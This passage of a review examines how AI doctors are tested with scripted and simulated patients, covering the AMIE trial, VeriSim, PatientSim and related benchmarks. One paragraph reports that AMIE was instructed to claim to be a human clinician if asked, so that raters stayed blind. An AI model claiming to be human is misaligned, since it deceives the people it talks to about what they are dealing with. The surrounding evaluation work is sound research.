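The best plan depends on which tablets the patient is taking. Suppose a doctor follows the plan for version 3 when the patient is the one in version 4. The doctor doesn't know that she takes ibuprofen, which, on the illustrative figures for this woman, doubles her risk of a major bleed while she takes apixaban. Her kidney result is also misleading, because some of the damage may come from the ibuprofen and could improve when she stops. Withholding apixaban as a precaution would leave her with a high risk of a stroke.

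The marking items follow from the plans:

| Marking item | Versions |
|---|---|
| Asks what she takes for her knee or buys without a prescription | All |
| Asks about earlier bleeding | All |
| Warns her to check any painkiller for ibuprofen | All |
| Starts apixaban and explains why | All |
| Finds out that the tablets contain ibuprofen | 2 and 4 |
| Stops the ibuprofen and offers something else for the knee | 2 and 4 |
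| Asks whether she fears a stroke or a bleed more | 3 and 4 |
| Adds a drug that reduces stomach acid | 3 and 4 |
| Arranges another kidney test | 4 |

Asking about the knee earns a mark in every version of the scenario, because a doctor can't know in advance which patient has the dangerous tablets. Giving the warning also earns a mark in every version, so a doctor who never finds the ibuprofen still gets some credit for telling the patient enough to discover it at home.

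A simple total would still be misleading. Two AI systems could each get three of the six marks in version 2. The first asks about the knee and about earlier bleeding and starts apixaban, but never asks what is in the tablets. The second asks about the knee, finds the ibuprofen and stops it, but forgets the apixaban. The first leaves her at risk of a bleed, and the second leaves her at risk of a stroke. The marker should therefore also record whether the final plan is safe and, if it isn't, what the danger is.

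With four versions, a tester can see whether the difficulties make each other worse. Suppose a system attempts each version 20 times and produces a safe plan 19 times in version 1, 15 times in version 2, 16 times in version 3 and 7 times in version 4. The hidden drug alone reduces the number of safe plans by four, and the added conditions alone reduce it by three. If the two effects added up, version 4 would have 12 safe plans. The five additional failures might occur because the system uses its questions on her kidneys and stomach and never asks about her knee. With only 20 attempts per version, some of that gap could also be due to chance.

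A second visit would make the set harder to write, because the patient's condition would depend on whether the doctor stopped the ibuprofen at the first visit. If she is still taking it, her stomach may have started to bleed. The scenario writer could borrow the AMIE solution and have a pharmacist spot the problem between visits, but then candidates who missed the drug would get no second chance to find it. Writing two scripts for the second visit would be more realistic, but not all candidates would face the same patient.

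### How a scenario can go wrong

A scenario is unfair if it takes marks off for missing a fact that nobody could discover. Suppose the woman has thrown away the box, can't remember the name and denies buying any tablets. No question would reveal the ibuprofen, and a candidate who suspected it would only be guessing. Such patients exist, and a test can include one, but only to see whether the candidate gives a warning or chooses a plan that is safe whether or not she took the drug. A few doctors can play the scenario before anyone uses it to check that the fact can be found. If none of them finds it, the author should be able to name a reasonable question that would have revealed it.

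Sometimes a doctor can discover a fact by asking, but the script doesn't make clear which question should reveal it. In the notes for the woman with rheumatoid arthritis, her background lists smoking under "lifestyle", but the answers for the actor put it under "social history". The lifestyle answer covers her desk job, dance classes and diet. A doctor who asked about her lifestyle might therefore hear about the smoking from one actor but not from another. A better rule would list the kinds of question that should reveal the fact, as the rule about the supermarket tablets does.

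A clue can also be too obvious. If the woman with atrial fibrillation said, "I take nothing else, or at least nothing from a doctor," almost anyone would ask what she meant. A pattern across the scenarios can also give the answer away. If only the patients with hidden ibuprofen had a sore knee, an AI system that had seen a few of the scenarios could learn to treat every sore knee as a sign of hidden ibuprofen, so the patient has a sore knee in all four versions.

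A scenario may also have no agreed answer. In version 3, one specialist might start apixaban at once while another thinks the old ulcer makes it too dangerous. If the reference plan follows one of them, a system could lose marks for agreeing with the other. The writer can settle some of these disputes in the script. For example, the actor could say, if asked, that she nursed her husband after his stroke and fears a stroke far more than another bleed. Most doctors would then probably choose apixaban. For the remaining disputes, several clinicians could write plans independently, and the marking could accept any plan that enough of them support. This takes more work than using one person's plan, but it shows which marking items are matters of opinion.

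Finally, a script may make a patient contradict herself by accident. At her third visit, the woman with rheumatoid arthritis takes methotrexate and prednisone. But when asked about past illnesses and medicines, she is still scripted to say, as at the first visit, that she is healthy and "occasionally" takes ibuprofen. Someone probably copied the paragraph and forgot to update it. An actor who followed it would leave out two important drugs. In a test that uses inconsistent information on purpose, this kind of mistake can turn a base scenario into a hard one.

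### Converting cases written for students

Writing new scenarios takes a lot of clinicians' time. Liang and colleagues avoided most of this work by adapting existing cases for their benchmark, MedSP1000. The cases come from MedEdPORTAL, an open-access collection of peer-reviewed teaching resources by medical educators in the United States. The team started with 1,073 articles and more than 22,000 attached files, and produced 1,638 cases in 17 specialties. The cases have 24,602 marking items in total, or about 15 each.

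The original files mix information meant for different people. A teacher's guide might contain the patient's story, the test results and the marking sheet in one document. An automated process converted the files to a common format and divided each case into the four packets, one for each role in the simulation. A last step checked for leaks between packets. For example, if the marking sheet has an item for asking about ibuprofen, the AI under test must not see it. The patient simulator shouldn't see it either, because it might then mention ibuprofen too readily.

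Twelve clinicians checked 100 of the converted cases, two to a case, and gave them an average of 4.78 out of 5. The high rating means that the cases were complete, faithful to the original material and suitable for a text simulation, but not necessarily that the patients resemble those in a clinic. The clinicians also corrected the errors they found, and Liang and colleagues offer these 100 cases as a separate, verified set. The other 1,538 have had only the automatic check.

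Teaching cases have some advantages over newly written ones. Other educators have reviewed them, and students have already used many of them in courses. They also cover situations that a set based on treatment guidelines might leave out, such as telling a diabetic patient about a medical error or assessing suicide risk in a primary care visit. But each author chose difficulties to suit a lesson, and the cases don't come in matched pairs, so if an AI system does badly on a case with a reluctant patient, there is no easier version of the same case to compare it with. Some models may also have been trained on the cases, because the collection is public.

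MedSP1000 and the AMIE trial deal differently with candidates who leave the expected path. In MedSP1000, the environment controller moves the case forward only when the teaching material allows it, and it doesn't invent results for tests that the material doesn't mention. This keeps the case the same for every model, but a model that orders a sensible but unexpected test gets no result, whereas a hospital would return one.

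### The dispute over contrived cases

The first version of the AMIE paper submitted to *Nature* didn't include the scenarios, so the referees couldn't judge how realistic they were. One of the few cases they could see was the patient with phaeochromocytoma, a rare disease. According to the *Peer Review File*, the first referee wrote that the case "seems really contrived" and wondered what the others were like. The referee said that the disease doesn't usually present so obviously.

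The researchers replied that they had designed this case to test whether AMIE would recognise a rare disease that a doctor must not miss. They agreed that the headaches, sweating and high blood pressure gave ample clues early on. They said the full set ranged from common diseases with typical symptoms to complex cases with uncertain diagnoses, unusual symptoms or multimorbidity. They added the overview table of all 120 scenarios and the complete material for two of them.

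The reply explains why the clues were there but doesn't answer the objection. A patient with all the classic symptoms tests whether a system knows the textbook description, not whether it can recognise the disease in someone who mentions only headaches and says nothing about sweating until asked. However, the case was one of the 20 preparation scenarios, so it didn't count towards the trial's scores, and one obvious case is weak evidence about the other 119.

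A scenario with an obvious diagnosis can still be a useful test of management. AMIE suspected the right disease in this patient, but the same referee compared its plan with the BMJ guideline and noticed two omissions. The plan didn't mention genetic testing or explicitly consider whether the patient's blood pressure was already dangerously high. The researchers accepted both points and added them to the caption of the published plan.

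The first referee wasn't satisfied with the overview table and two full scenarios, and wrote in a later round that the two cases were a reason to be wary of the rest. The second referee, Cheng-Kuang Wu, also encouraged the researchers to release everything. They agreed, and the first referee called the release "an excellent contribution".

In the published paper, Liévin and colleagues concede part of the criticism. They say that their scenarios had definitive answers, which made scoring more reliable, and that the mix of cases did not represent a real clinic. The cases also required little searching through old records, which real patients' cases often require. From one visit to the next, the patient's story kept mostly to the main complaint. This last limit matters most for the scenarios with multimorbidity, because a real patient with three diseases may well come back about a different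 one.

The release includes all 120 scenarios and AMIE's output for each. Readers can check how obvious the clues are, whether a question could have uncovered each hidden fact, and whether AMIE asked it. The human doctors' conversations are available for only two scenarios, rheumatoid arthritis and coeliac disease, both from the Canadian half of the set. For the other 98 scenarios in the trial, readers can't check whether the doctors asked the questions that AMIE missed.

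## What the AMIE trial found

Specialist physicians judged AMIE's treatment plans appropriate more often than those of primary care doctors at all three visits. But Liévin and colleagues report results only for all 100 scenarios, base and hard together, so readers can't tell how much an unreliable history or a second disease worsened the performance of either AMIE or the doctors.

### How the trial worked

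Eleven primary care doctors in Canada and ten in India took part, along with 21 patient actors from the same two countries. The doctors had a median of nine years' experience after training. For each scenario, one actor went through the story twice, once with AMIE and once with a doctor, in random order. Each run consisted of three visits by text chat. Weeks or months could pass between visits in the story, but the real gap was only a day or two. The doctors could also take notes and reread the transcripts of earlier visits, so the trial was an easy test of their memory.

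After each visit, AMIE and the doctor filled in the same questionnaire. It asked for a ranked list of possible diagnoses, the relevant guidelines and a management plan. It also asked about competing priorities, side effects and the patient's prognosis. The doctors could read the guidelines for as long as they liked after the chat.

Thirty specialists from India and North America then rated the transcripts and questionnaires. Three specialists in the relevant field rated each scenario independently. The researchers used the median of their scores, or the majority answer for yes-or-no questions. The actors also gave ratings.

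The researchers didn't tell the actors or the specialists which conversations were AMIE's. AMIE had instructions, included in the trial's supplement, to say that it was a human clinician if the subject came up. As in the earlier AMIE study, its style may still have revealed which conversations were its own. In the rheumatoid arthritis case, AMIE wrote long, warm messages with numbered questions, while the doctor's messages were short and had typing errors.

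### One agent talks and another plans

AMIE consists of two agents, which are programs based on Google's Gemini models. The dialogue agent talks to the patient. For each message, it decides what to say or ask next, drafts a reply and edits the draft, all within a few seconds. The management agent plans the tests and treatment, which takes about 80 seconds. It searches the library of guidelines, writes four draft plans, and merges them into one with the full text of about six guidelines as input. The dialogue agent uses the latest plan to steer its questions. The researchers acknowledge in the *Peer Review File* that this plan can be a few messages out of date.

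This division of work matters for patients with several diseases, because a program that has to reply within seconds can't work through hundreds of pages first. The management agent can process the guidelines for atrial fibrillation and kidney disease together, so it has a chance to detect conflicts between them. It may still miss them, as the models that Xie and Du tested usually did. Liévin and colleagues describe the agent's reasoning as three steps: analyse the patient, set goals, and write a plan with citations. Wu and colleagues got safer plans by making models list the conflicts before prescribing, but AMIE has no separate step for that.

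The dialogue agent's instructions could cause trouble with unreliable histories, because they forbid it to ask for information that it already has or has already asked for. This spares patients some repetition, but asking again in a different way is one of the main ways to check a doubtful answer. The agent also keeps a running summary of the patient, with entries for confirmed symptoms, symptoms the patient doesn't have, past illnesses and medicines, but none for answers that might be wrong. If the woman with atrial fibrillation said that she didn't take ibuprofen, AMIE might record that as a fact. The instructions would still allow it to ask what she takes for her knee, since that is a new question.

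### How the specialists rated the plans

The table gives the share of scenarios in which the specialists' rating was favourable, with AMIE's figure first and the doctors' second.

| AMIE / doctors | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall plan appropriate | 95% / 72% | 96% / 80% | 98% / 81% |
| Treatment appropriate | 87% / 66% | 90% / 62% | 94% / 71% |
| Treatment precise enough | 96% / 62% | 95% / 65% | 95% / 67% |

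All nine differences were statistically significant. AMIE also chose appropriate tests more often at the second and third visits. The doctors scored slightly higher on a few measures, such as avoiding unnecessary tests at the third visit (90% versus 88%), but none of these differences was significant.

At the third visit, the specialists judged 19% of the doctors' plans inappropriate overall, but only 11% contained a clinically significant error. For AMIE, both figures were 2%.

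After the first visit, the gap between AMIE and the doctors narrowed for the overall plan, from 23 percentage points to 16 and then 17, but widened for treatment, from 21 points to 28 and then 23. Liévin and colleagues write that the gap closed, but it remained wide on both measures.

The article summarises the result by calling AMIE "non-inferior" to the doctors. In medical trials this usually means that a new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The article gives no such margin and tests only whether the scores differ. This matters little for the measures in the table, where AMIE was well ahead, but the claim is weaker for measures where the scores were close.

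Two of the smaller differences have reported P values that can't be right. (A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if chance alone were at work.) At the second visit, 100% of AMIE's follow-up recommendations and 97% of the doctors' were appropriate, with a reported P value below 0.001. The researchers used McNemar's test, which counts only the scenarios in which one side succeeded and the other failed. AMIE succeeded in all three of these. Chance alone would produce a split that one-sided a quarter of the time, as with three coin tosses, so the P value should be about 0.25. The result for treatments that follow guidelines at the first visit (91% against 87%, P = 0.014) has the same problem. The third referee had questioned an earlier version of the follow-up figure, and the researchers replied that they had resolved one inconsistency. Misprints seem the most likely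 explanation, and the large differences in the table don't depend on these figures.

The gap in precision was the widest of all at the first visit. A precise plan names the drug, the dose and how long to take it. At the second visit in the rheumatoid arthritis case, AMIE's plan specified 7.5 mg of methotrexate once a week, with folic acid and a schedule for raising the dose. The doctor told the patient about a class of medicines and gave four examples but didn't say which one she would get, so a pharmacist couldn't have filled the prescription. But the doctors were typing into a research questionnaire. The software in a real clinic would have required them to choose a drug and a dose, so some of the gap may reflect how much they bothered to write down.

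### Ratings closest to the two difficulties

Several of the specialists' other ratings are more relevant to hard scenarios. They cover how well AMIE and the doctors took the patient's history, handled competing priorities and remembered earlier visits, and whether they made anything up (confabulation).

The researchers compared AMIE with the doctors on ten features of management reasoning, including competing priorities. The specialists rated all ten and the actors rated seven, for a total of 51 comparisons over three visits. Across these comparisons, AMIE got the better rating in a median of 47% of scenarios, the doctor did in a median of 7%, and the two tied in a median of 49%. These are separate medians, so they don't add up to 100%. AMIE and the doctors confabulated about equally often. Liévin and colleagues attribute AMIE's performance partly to its two agents and its practice of citing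 guidelines.

The specialists mostly agreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the supplement reports 0.75 for eliciting past illnesses, 0.85 for eliciting medicines, 0.88 for remembering earlier visits, 0.93 for competing priorities and 1 for confabulation. These figures measure only whether the specialists agreed that AMIE did at least as well as the doctor, so all three could have agreed and still overlooked the same thing.

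The rheumatoid arthritis case, one of two for which the researchers published every rating, suggests that this can happen. According to the transcripts in *Detailed view of two sample scenarios*, the doctor at the first visit asked whether the woman had any other medical problems, "such as kidney problems or stomach ulcers", and whether she was allergic to any medicine, before advising her to continue with ibuprofen. AMIE gave her the same advice, with a warning to limit the dose, but did not ask about other illnesses or allergies. The specialists nevertheless rated the doctor's eliciting of past illnesses "unfavorable" and AMIE's neutral.

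At the third visit, the doctor asked the patient which medicines she was taking and learned that she was on methotrexate, prednisone and ibuprofen. AMIE asked only whether the methotrexate had side effects. It never found out about the prednisone, a corticosteroid, and suggested trying corticosteroids if her pain got worse. It also didn't find out that she was still taking ibuprofen. AMIE's written plan after the second visit had said to stop the ibuprofen because of the methotrexate, but AMIE hadn't told her this in the chat. The specialists rated AMIE "favorable" and the doctor neutral for eliciting medicines at the third visit.

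AMIE had asked much more about the pain and how it affected her life, and it was far kinder. That good impression may have raised its ratings on unrelated qualities. This is a single case, which the researchers picked to illustrate strengths and weaknesses on both sides, so it can't show how often the ratings went wrong like this. But the questions AMIE skipped are the ones that matter most in a hard scenario, such as the one with the old ulcer and the hidden ibuprofen. On a checklist with the item "asks what medicines the patient is taking", the doctor would have earned the mark and AMIE would not.

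The scores for competing priorities are also hard to interpret in this case. The questionnaire asked whether any competing priorities had affected the plan, and both AMIE and the doctor answered "N/A" after every visit, which was reasonable because the woman has only one disease. The actor said that the item didn't apply or was impossible to rate. But the specialists rated AMIE favourably on it at the second and third visits, and the doctor unfavourably at the first and second. They may have been judging the general quality of the consultation. If so, an average over all 100 scenarios would partly reflect patients who had no competing priorities.

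### No separate results for the hard scenarios

The supplement lists which difficulty the researchers added to each pair of scenarios, but it doesn't break down the results by difficulty. Its analyses cover agreement between raters, the performance of different versions of AMIE and other models' performance on questions about medicines. At the first visit, the specialists judged five of AMIE's plans and 28 of the doctors' plans inappropriate. Without a breakdown by difficulty, it is unclear whether those plans came mostly from the hard scenarios or were spread evenly across the whole set.

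Readers can't work out whether AMIE's lead over the doctors grew or shrank when the patient was difficult, because the researchers published the specialists' ratings for only two of the 100 scenarios. The researchers could show this with data they already have, even in a simple table of base and hard scores.

### A rerun with newer models

The third referee asked whether AMIE's ability came from Google's medical training, the two agents, or the underlying Gemini model. The researchers therefore reran all 100 scenarios without people. A patient simulator based on Gemini 2.5 Flash played the patients, and another copy of the same model marked the results. They tested 12 versions of the AI doctor by combining three models with four set-ups, which ranged from a simple prompt to the full pair of agents.

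The table compares three of the 12 versions. It gives the share of the 300 visits that the automated marker rated favourably.

| | Gemini 1.5 Flash, simple prompt | AMIE as in the trial | Gemini 2.5 Flash, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicits medicines | 90.7% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| Elicits past illnesses | 94.0% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Elicits family history | 64.3% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Handles competing priorities | 63.7% | 68.7% | 92.3% |
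| Overall plan appropriate | 77.7% | 72.3% | 95.0% |

In the trial, AMIE used a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash that Google had trained further on medical conversations. Palepu and colleagues had described this system in 2025, so it was old by the time *Nature* published the trial. The extra training and the two agents made AMIE better at taking a history than plain Gemini 1.5 Flash, but its plans scored slightly worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no medical training and only a simple prompt, clearly beat AMIE on plans and competing priorities. Adding the agents to Gemini 2.5 Flash made little difference.

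Some of that lead may reflect bias, because Gemini 2.5 Flash was marking its own consultations. It also rated only 72.3% of the trial version's plans as appropriate, even though it counted neutral ratings as favourable, while the specialists approved 95 to 98% with a stricter cut-off. Its scores therefore can't replace the specialists', though they may still be useful for comparing versions.

Better evidence for the newer models comes from RxQA, a set of 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines that the researchers wrote with Gemini and pharmacists then corrected. With drug information to consult, AMIE answered 57.9% of the harder questions correctly and the doctors 47.8%. Their scores on the easier questions did not differ significantly. On the half of the questions based on American drug labels, AMIE scored 72.0%, plain Gemini 2.5 Pro 74.7% and GPT-5 76.3%. AMIE had the harder task,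 because it had to find the right labels while the plain models received them. Pharmacists chose the correct answers, so an AI judge's preferences can't explain the result.

The third referee asked whether newer versions of the underlying model had already made AMIE unnecessary. In the published article, Liévin and colleagues accept that the rerun "challenged the strict necessity" of some of the training and of the two agents, but they argue that their evaluation method will outlast this system.

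The most puzzling result of the rerun is that almost every version of the AI doctor scored near 100% for eliciting medicines, even though the scenarios were hard and some included a patient who was not fully truthful. Perhaps the simulated patients disclosed hidden information too easily, or the marker may have given credit for asking about medicines whether or not the answer was complete. In either case, a score of 99% doesn't mean that AMIE found 99% of the hidden medicines. The scores also leave almost no room for a better system to score higher.

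### Were the doctors a fair standard?

The first referee, a physician, thought the doctor in the rheumatoid arthritis case was "highly questionable" and had jumped to a conclusion without asking enough questions. The referee showed the transcript to other physicians, who were also concerned. The doctor in the coeliac disease case seemed much more normal to the referee. In their commentary on the two cases, the researchers concede that the first doctor could come across as abrupt, and suggest that the unfamiliar text chat may explain this.

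If many of the doctors performed below their usual standard, AMIE's lead over them is less impressive. AMIE's own scores might be inflated too, because each specialist rated AMIE and the doctor on the same scenario, and a patient response looks better next to a curt one. The specialists still rated the brusque doctor's plans appropriate overall at all three visits, as they did AMIE's. But they rated the doctor's treatments inappropriate at every visit and AMIE's inappropriate at the second.

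The choice of guidelines probably also favoured AMIE. The specialists judged plans partly by how well they followed British guidelines, but none of the doctors practised in Britain. After every visit, the doctor in the rheumatoid arthritis case named Canadian guidelines as an acceptable alternative. When the third referee raised this, the researchers pointed out that the doctors could consult the British guidelines throughout the study. They concede in the article that doctors don't normally work by looking up unfamiliar guidelines.

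Other features of the trial helped the doctors. In ordinary practice, a doctor might see the patient again after three months and have forgotten much of the story. It is less clear how typing orders as free text affected AMIE. Liévin and colleagues think AMIE would do better with a clinic's ordering system, which offers standard doses and warnings, but these would presumably help doctors too.

The first referee also tried AMIE in person and was unimpressed. It was slow, and it asked a lot of questions without seeming to narrow down the diagnosis, like "a medical student without diagnostic abilities". This is one person's experience, and the specialists in the trial, who read the transcripts and didn't have to wait for replies, judged AMIE very differently.

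### Errors in AMIE's reasoning

Before writing a plan, the management agent writes out its reasoning in a reasoning trace. The first referee pointed out that one published trace, for a patient taking escitalopram for depression, recommended teaching the patient the warning signs of a heart attack and a stroke. This advice didn't appear in the final plan. The researchers agreed that it was irrelevant and added a note to the figure.

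The referee wanted to know how often this happens and how often it leads to a wrong answer, arguing that if one faulty trace can end in a good plan, another will eventually end in a bad one. Liévin and colleagues answer in the article that a full count was beyond the scope of their work. They suggest adding agents that criticise the reasoning and check the citations, and they give these hidden errors as one reason AMIE is not ready for use with patients. The second referee accepted this because nobody can yet remove all reasoning errors from language models.

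The transcripts show that some bad advice reached the patient actors. In the coeliac disease case, AMIE ordered a coeliac blood test at the first visit and, in the same exchange, advised the man to eat less bread, pasta and cereal "to help with diagnosis". Coeliac disease is a reaction to gluten, and eating less gluten before the test can cause a false negative. A real patient who followed the advice might have gone undiagnosed. The advice made no difference in the trial because the script supplied the same test results at the second visit whatever the man had eaten.

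## Patients played by language models

The AMIE researchers replaced their actors with a patient simulator for the rerun. Many tests use simulators from the start, usually because actors are expensive and their availability is limited, as Kyung, Chung and colleagues (2025) note in *PatientSim*. Mansouri and colleagues ran their simulator, VeriSim, through 2,100 consultations with seven AI doctors, each typically taking about two minutes or less.

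Simulators also give test designers finer control than actors do. VeriSim can make a patient slightly more forgetful without changing anything else in the case. An actor told to be "one step more forgetful" has to guess what that means, and may guess differently the next day. The simulator's wording still varies from run to run, but its instructions stay the same.

Language models are difficult to use as simulated patients mainly because developers train them to give full, helpful answers, which most patients don't give. In an example from *Patients With Personality* (Schlager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2026), a doctor asks a simulated patient, "What brings you in today?" The patient replies that the chest pain has lasted 3.3 hours and rates 8 out of 10, then lists two other diseases, two medicines, a father's fatal heart attack, and drinking and smoking habits. According to *State-Aware Virtual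 Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026), the two most common problems with simulated patients are that they overshare in this way and that they behave too much alike.

### Six kinds of noise

Mansouri and colleagues use "noise" to mean whatever makes a patient's account less clear than the medical record. They divide it into six kinds and grade each from 0 (an ideal patient) to 4 (extreme).

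| Kind of noise | Clinical basis | Patient's behaviour at level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | People forget symptoms, merge separate episodes and recall events that never happened | Confuses the order of events |
| Health literacy | 36% of American adults have limited health literacy | Uses very basic words and can't say how bad a symptom is |
| Emotional state | Anxiety makes symptoms feel stronger | Expects the worst and exaggerates every symptom |
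| Communication style | Patients rarely describe symptoms in textbook order, and some ramble | Keeps changing the subject |
| Social and cultural factors | Stigma makes people hide sensitive habits | Denies drinking or drug use until the doctor asks sympathetically |
| Cognitive processing | Many patients diagnose themselves online | Insists on a self-diagnosis and asks for specific tests |

These overlap with the earlier classification of unreliable histories. The clinical research shows that such patients exist, but the levels are short descriptions for the model to act out. One level 3 instruction is to "point vaguely to body areas", which is hard to do in a text chat.

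In the main experiment, each patient had two kinds of noise at levels 1 to 3. The 300 cases came from a synthetic collection and the records of a real emergency department.

### How VeriSim checks each answer

A model that plays a confused patient may invent symptoms, so VeriSim checks every answer in three steps before it reaches the AI doctor.

In the first step, a language model writes the patient's reply. Its instructions contain the patient's symptoms, medicines, conditions, past procedures and allergies, along with the conversation so far and the two kinds of noise. The model is told not to volunteer symptoms and to use fewer than 50 words.

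In the second step, the same language model verifies the reply, using different instructions. It first splits the reply into separate medical claims. For each claim, a search finds the five closest entries in a database built from the Unified Medical Language System, a collection of medical vocabularies from the US National Library of Medicine. The entries include facts such as which diseases a drug treats. The model then compares the claims and entries with the patient's record. If the patient takes metoprolol, "I take my blood pressure pill" passes, because metoprolol treats high blood pressure. "I take my diabetes pill" fails if the record contains neither diabetes nor a drug for it. "I feel weird" passes because it is too vague to check.

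If a claim fails, the third step sends the reply back to the simulator with an explanation of what was wrong. The simulator gets two attempts to correct it. If both fail, the patient says something harmless, such as "I'm not sure, can you ask me something else?" In a sample of failed claims, only 3% needed this fallback.

Without any check, the simulator made things up 24.2% of the time. A check without the database reduced this to 17.8%, and the full system reduced it to 6.7%. Mansouri and colleagues report that no claim flagged as false reached the AI doctor, which the design guarantees. The remaining errors are claims that the verifier missed. In a separate test, it caught 71 of 79 fabricated claims and wrongly rejected 5 of 121 true ones.

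VeriSim's patient is also not supposed to know the diagnosis, since someone who arrives with chest pain usually doesn't know that it is a heart attack. Mansouri and colleagues leave the diagnosis out of the record that the model receives. However, their published instructions name the disease and tell the model never to use that name, so the model has to play a patient who doesn't know the diagnosis it was given. The verifier checks for leaks, but it might miss a patient who mentions the most telling symptom a little too early.

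### What noise did to the AI doctors

All seven AI doctors made fewer correct diagnoses when the patients were noisy, even though their conversations were 34 to 55% longer.

| AI doctor | Correct, ideal patients | Correct, noisy patients | Drop in points | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 84.5% | 69.2% | 15.3 | 34.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82.1% | 65.5% | 16.6 | 35.3% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B (medical) | 79.2% | 63.1% | 16.1 | 36.0% |
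| Meditron-70B (medical) | 78.4% | 62.8% | 15.6 | 35.2% |
| BioMistral-7B (medical) | 64.2% | 41.8% | 22.4 | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.8% | 40.2% | 21.6 | 48.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.0% | 33.5% | 24.5 | 55.1% |

Correct diagnoses fell most for the small models, by 42% for Mistral-7B compared with 18% for the larger Qwen-2.5-72B. Extra training on medical text made little difference, perhaps because such text seldom contains patients who ramble or forget.

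Qwen-2.5-72B's score fell by 9.7 points with one kind of noise, 15.3 with two and 18.0 with three. With three, the patients also became less realistic, because they had to be forgetful, anxious and long-winded in under 50 words. The most common cause of a wrong diagnosis was a distracting remark. For example, a patient with pneumonia who talked about a family trip could lead the AI doctor to look for an infection caught while travelling.

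All seven models are old, so the results don't show how much noise would affect the best current ones. No human doctors questioned the same patients. Some of the lost accuracy may be impossible to recover, because a patient who can't remember an exact date can't give it, whatever the model asks.

Mansouri and colleagues also meant the noise to change only the patient's wording, but it made some replies unfaithful. As they raised both kinds of noise from level 0 to level 3, the share of faithful replies fell from 99.6% to 93.3%. They regard this as essentially flat, but unfaithful replies rose from 0.4% to 6.7%, which is probably still too few to explain most of a 15-point drop.

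Another simulator gives better evidence that wording matters. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues, 2026) tests a program that asks about a patient's medical history and recommends an antidepressant. The simulator rewords the facts in each patient's history, so that a course of psychotherapy might become "talked to someone". The program's first guess at the medical concept behind the patient's words was right 81.9% of the time for patients with proficient health literacy, but only 47.6% for those with limited health literacy. Its recommendations were also less accurate for patients with limited health literacy.

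### Personality and the timing of disclosure

Patients in PatientSim, a simulator by Kyung and colleagues, can be impatient, overanxious, distrustful, overly positive, talkative or neutral, with one of three levels of language ability and good or poor recall of past illnesses. These traits make 36 combinations, and a highly confused patient is the 37th. The cases come from hospital records and cover five diseases, including pneumonia and stroke, that a doctor could plausibly tell apart by conversation alone.

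Kyung and colleagues tested eight models as patients but did not compare AI doctors. Most of the models had trouble playing impatient or distrustful patients, possibly because developers train them to avoid hostile language. This is a drawback for tests of unreliable histories because a distrustful patient has more reason to withhold facts. Won and colleagues also found that PatientSim's answers often contained enough detail for a diagnosis. They made the patients vaguer, and clinicians found the new version more realistic.

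Schlager and colleagues focus on when the patient reveals each fact. Their simulator, Patients With Personality, defines a patient's character using six traits from a standard personality model, including honesty, emotionality and agreeableness. A hidden state controls how the patient talks and what the patient may reveal at each turn. When asked what is wrong, one patient says, "My chest hurts!", but mentions their father's heart disease only when the doctor asks about the family.

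The researchers compared their simulator with 30 recorded primary care visits from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The simulator revealed facts at about the same pace as the real patients, while earlier simulators revealed most facts near the start. This difference affected the AI doctors' scores on a test of whether a doctor takes account of the patient's circumstances. Error rates with the new simulator came closest to the rate in the real visits. Earlier simulators made the test too easy by giving the answer without being asked.

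*State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* criticises this design because the patient opens up after repeated, specific questions, rather than because the doctor has earned their trust. The man with angina might never mention sildenafil to a doctor who kept asking scornfully. VeriSim's level 3 instructions require sympathetic questions, but a language model has to judge whether they are sympathetic.

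### Scoring the questions separately from the diagnosis

An AI doctor can ask poor questions and still guess the right disease. *The Dialogue That Heals* (Gong, Wang et al., 2025) therefore introduces MAQuE, a benchmark with 3,000 simulated patients that scores the questions separately. It breaks each case into small facts, and the patient may reveal at most three per turn. The coverage score is the share of relevant facts that the AI doctor obtains. After up to ten rounds, GPT-5 diagnoses the patient from each model's conversation, so differences in accuracy should come from the questioning.

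GPT-5 diagnosed 40.4% of cases correctly from the opening complaint and 85.2% from the full case. Using GPT-4o's conversations, it diagnosed 69.2% correctly, which closed 64% of the gap between those two scores and was the best result among the models tested. GPT-4o obtained only 37.4% of the facts. The limit of ten rounds may be part of the reason, since it asked 9.6 questions on average.

More facts did not always lead to a better diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4 obtained 38.5% of the relevant facts and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 28.8%, but GPT-5 diagnosed slightly more accurately from Gemini's conversations (67.2% against 66.2%). Coverage, the share of relevant facts obtained, gives every fact equal weight, so in a hard scenario, finding out about sildenafil would raise coverage no more than finding out when the chest tightness began.

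The limit of three facts per turn keeps patients from reciting the whole case, but it doesn't make an embarrassing fact any harder to obtain than an ordinary one.

### When the case doesn't contain the answer

An AI doctor may ask whether the patient has ever smoked when the case doesn't mention smoking. PatientSim lets the model playing the patient make up an answer. With Llama 3.3 70B, the model Kyung and colleagues chose, about 39% of the informative sentences contained something that was not in the case. Four clinicians rated the plausibility of such additions at an average of 3.91 out of 4.

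Kyung and colleagues prefer a simulator that invents plausible details, because a patient who keeps saying "I don't know" limits what the doctor can explore. But a plausible invention can spoil a test. If the simulator makes up that the patient has never smoked, an AI doctor may reasonably rule out a disease that the real patient had.

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulated patient in its health cases a fixed set of authorised facts and rules for disclosing them. These facts stay the same even when the patient's personality and preferences change, and a fact that the case leaves unknown has to stay unknown. A separate audit checks whether the patient kept to the facts and to the assigned character. This approach makes marking fairer but the patient less lifelike. For example, if the case doesn't cover smoking, the patient can't say whether they have ever smoked,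 which most people know. Writing more complete cases would reduce the problem.

Deng and colleagues tested 20 models. Their health score measures how many of the expected questions a model asks. MiniMax M3 had the highest, 62.3 out of 100, but the lowest average across the five scored subjects, which include coding and mathematics. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 61.0 and GPT-6 Astra 59.0. GPT-6 Luna had the lowest health score, 39.7, which is consistent with its poor questioning in the tests by Ravenda and colleagues. Questioning well is evidently different from general ability, though this kind of score may also favour models that simply ask many questions.
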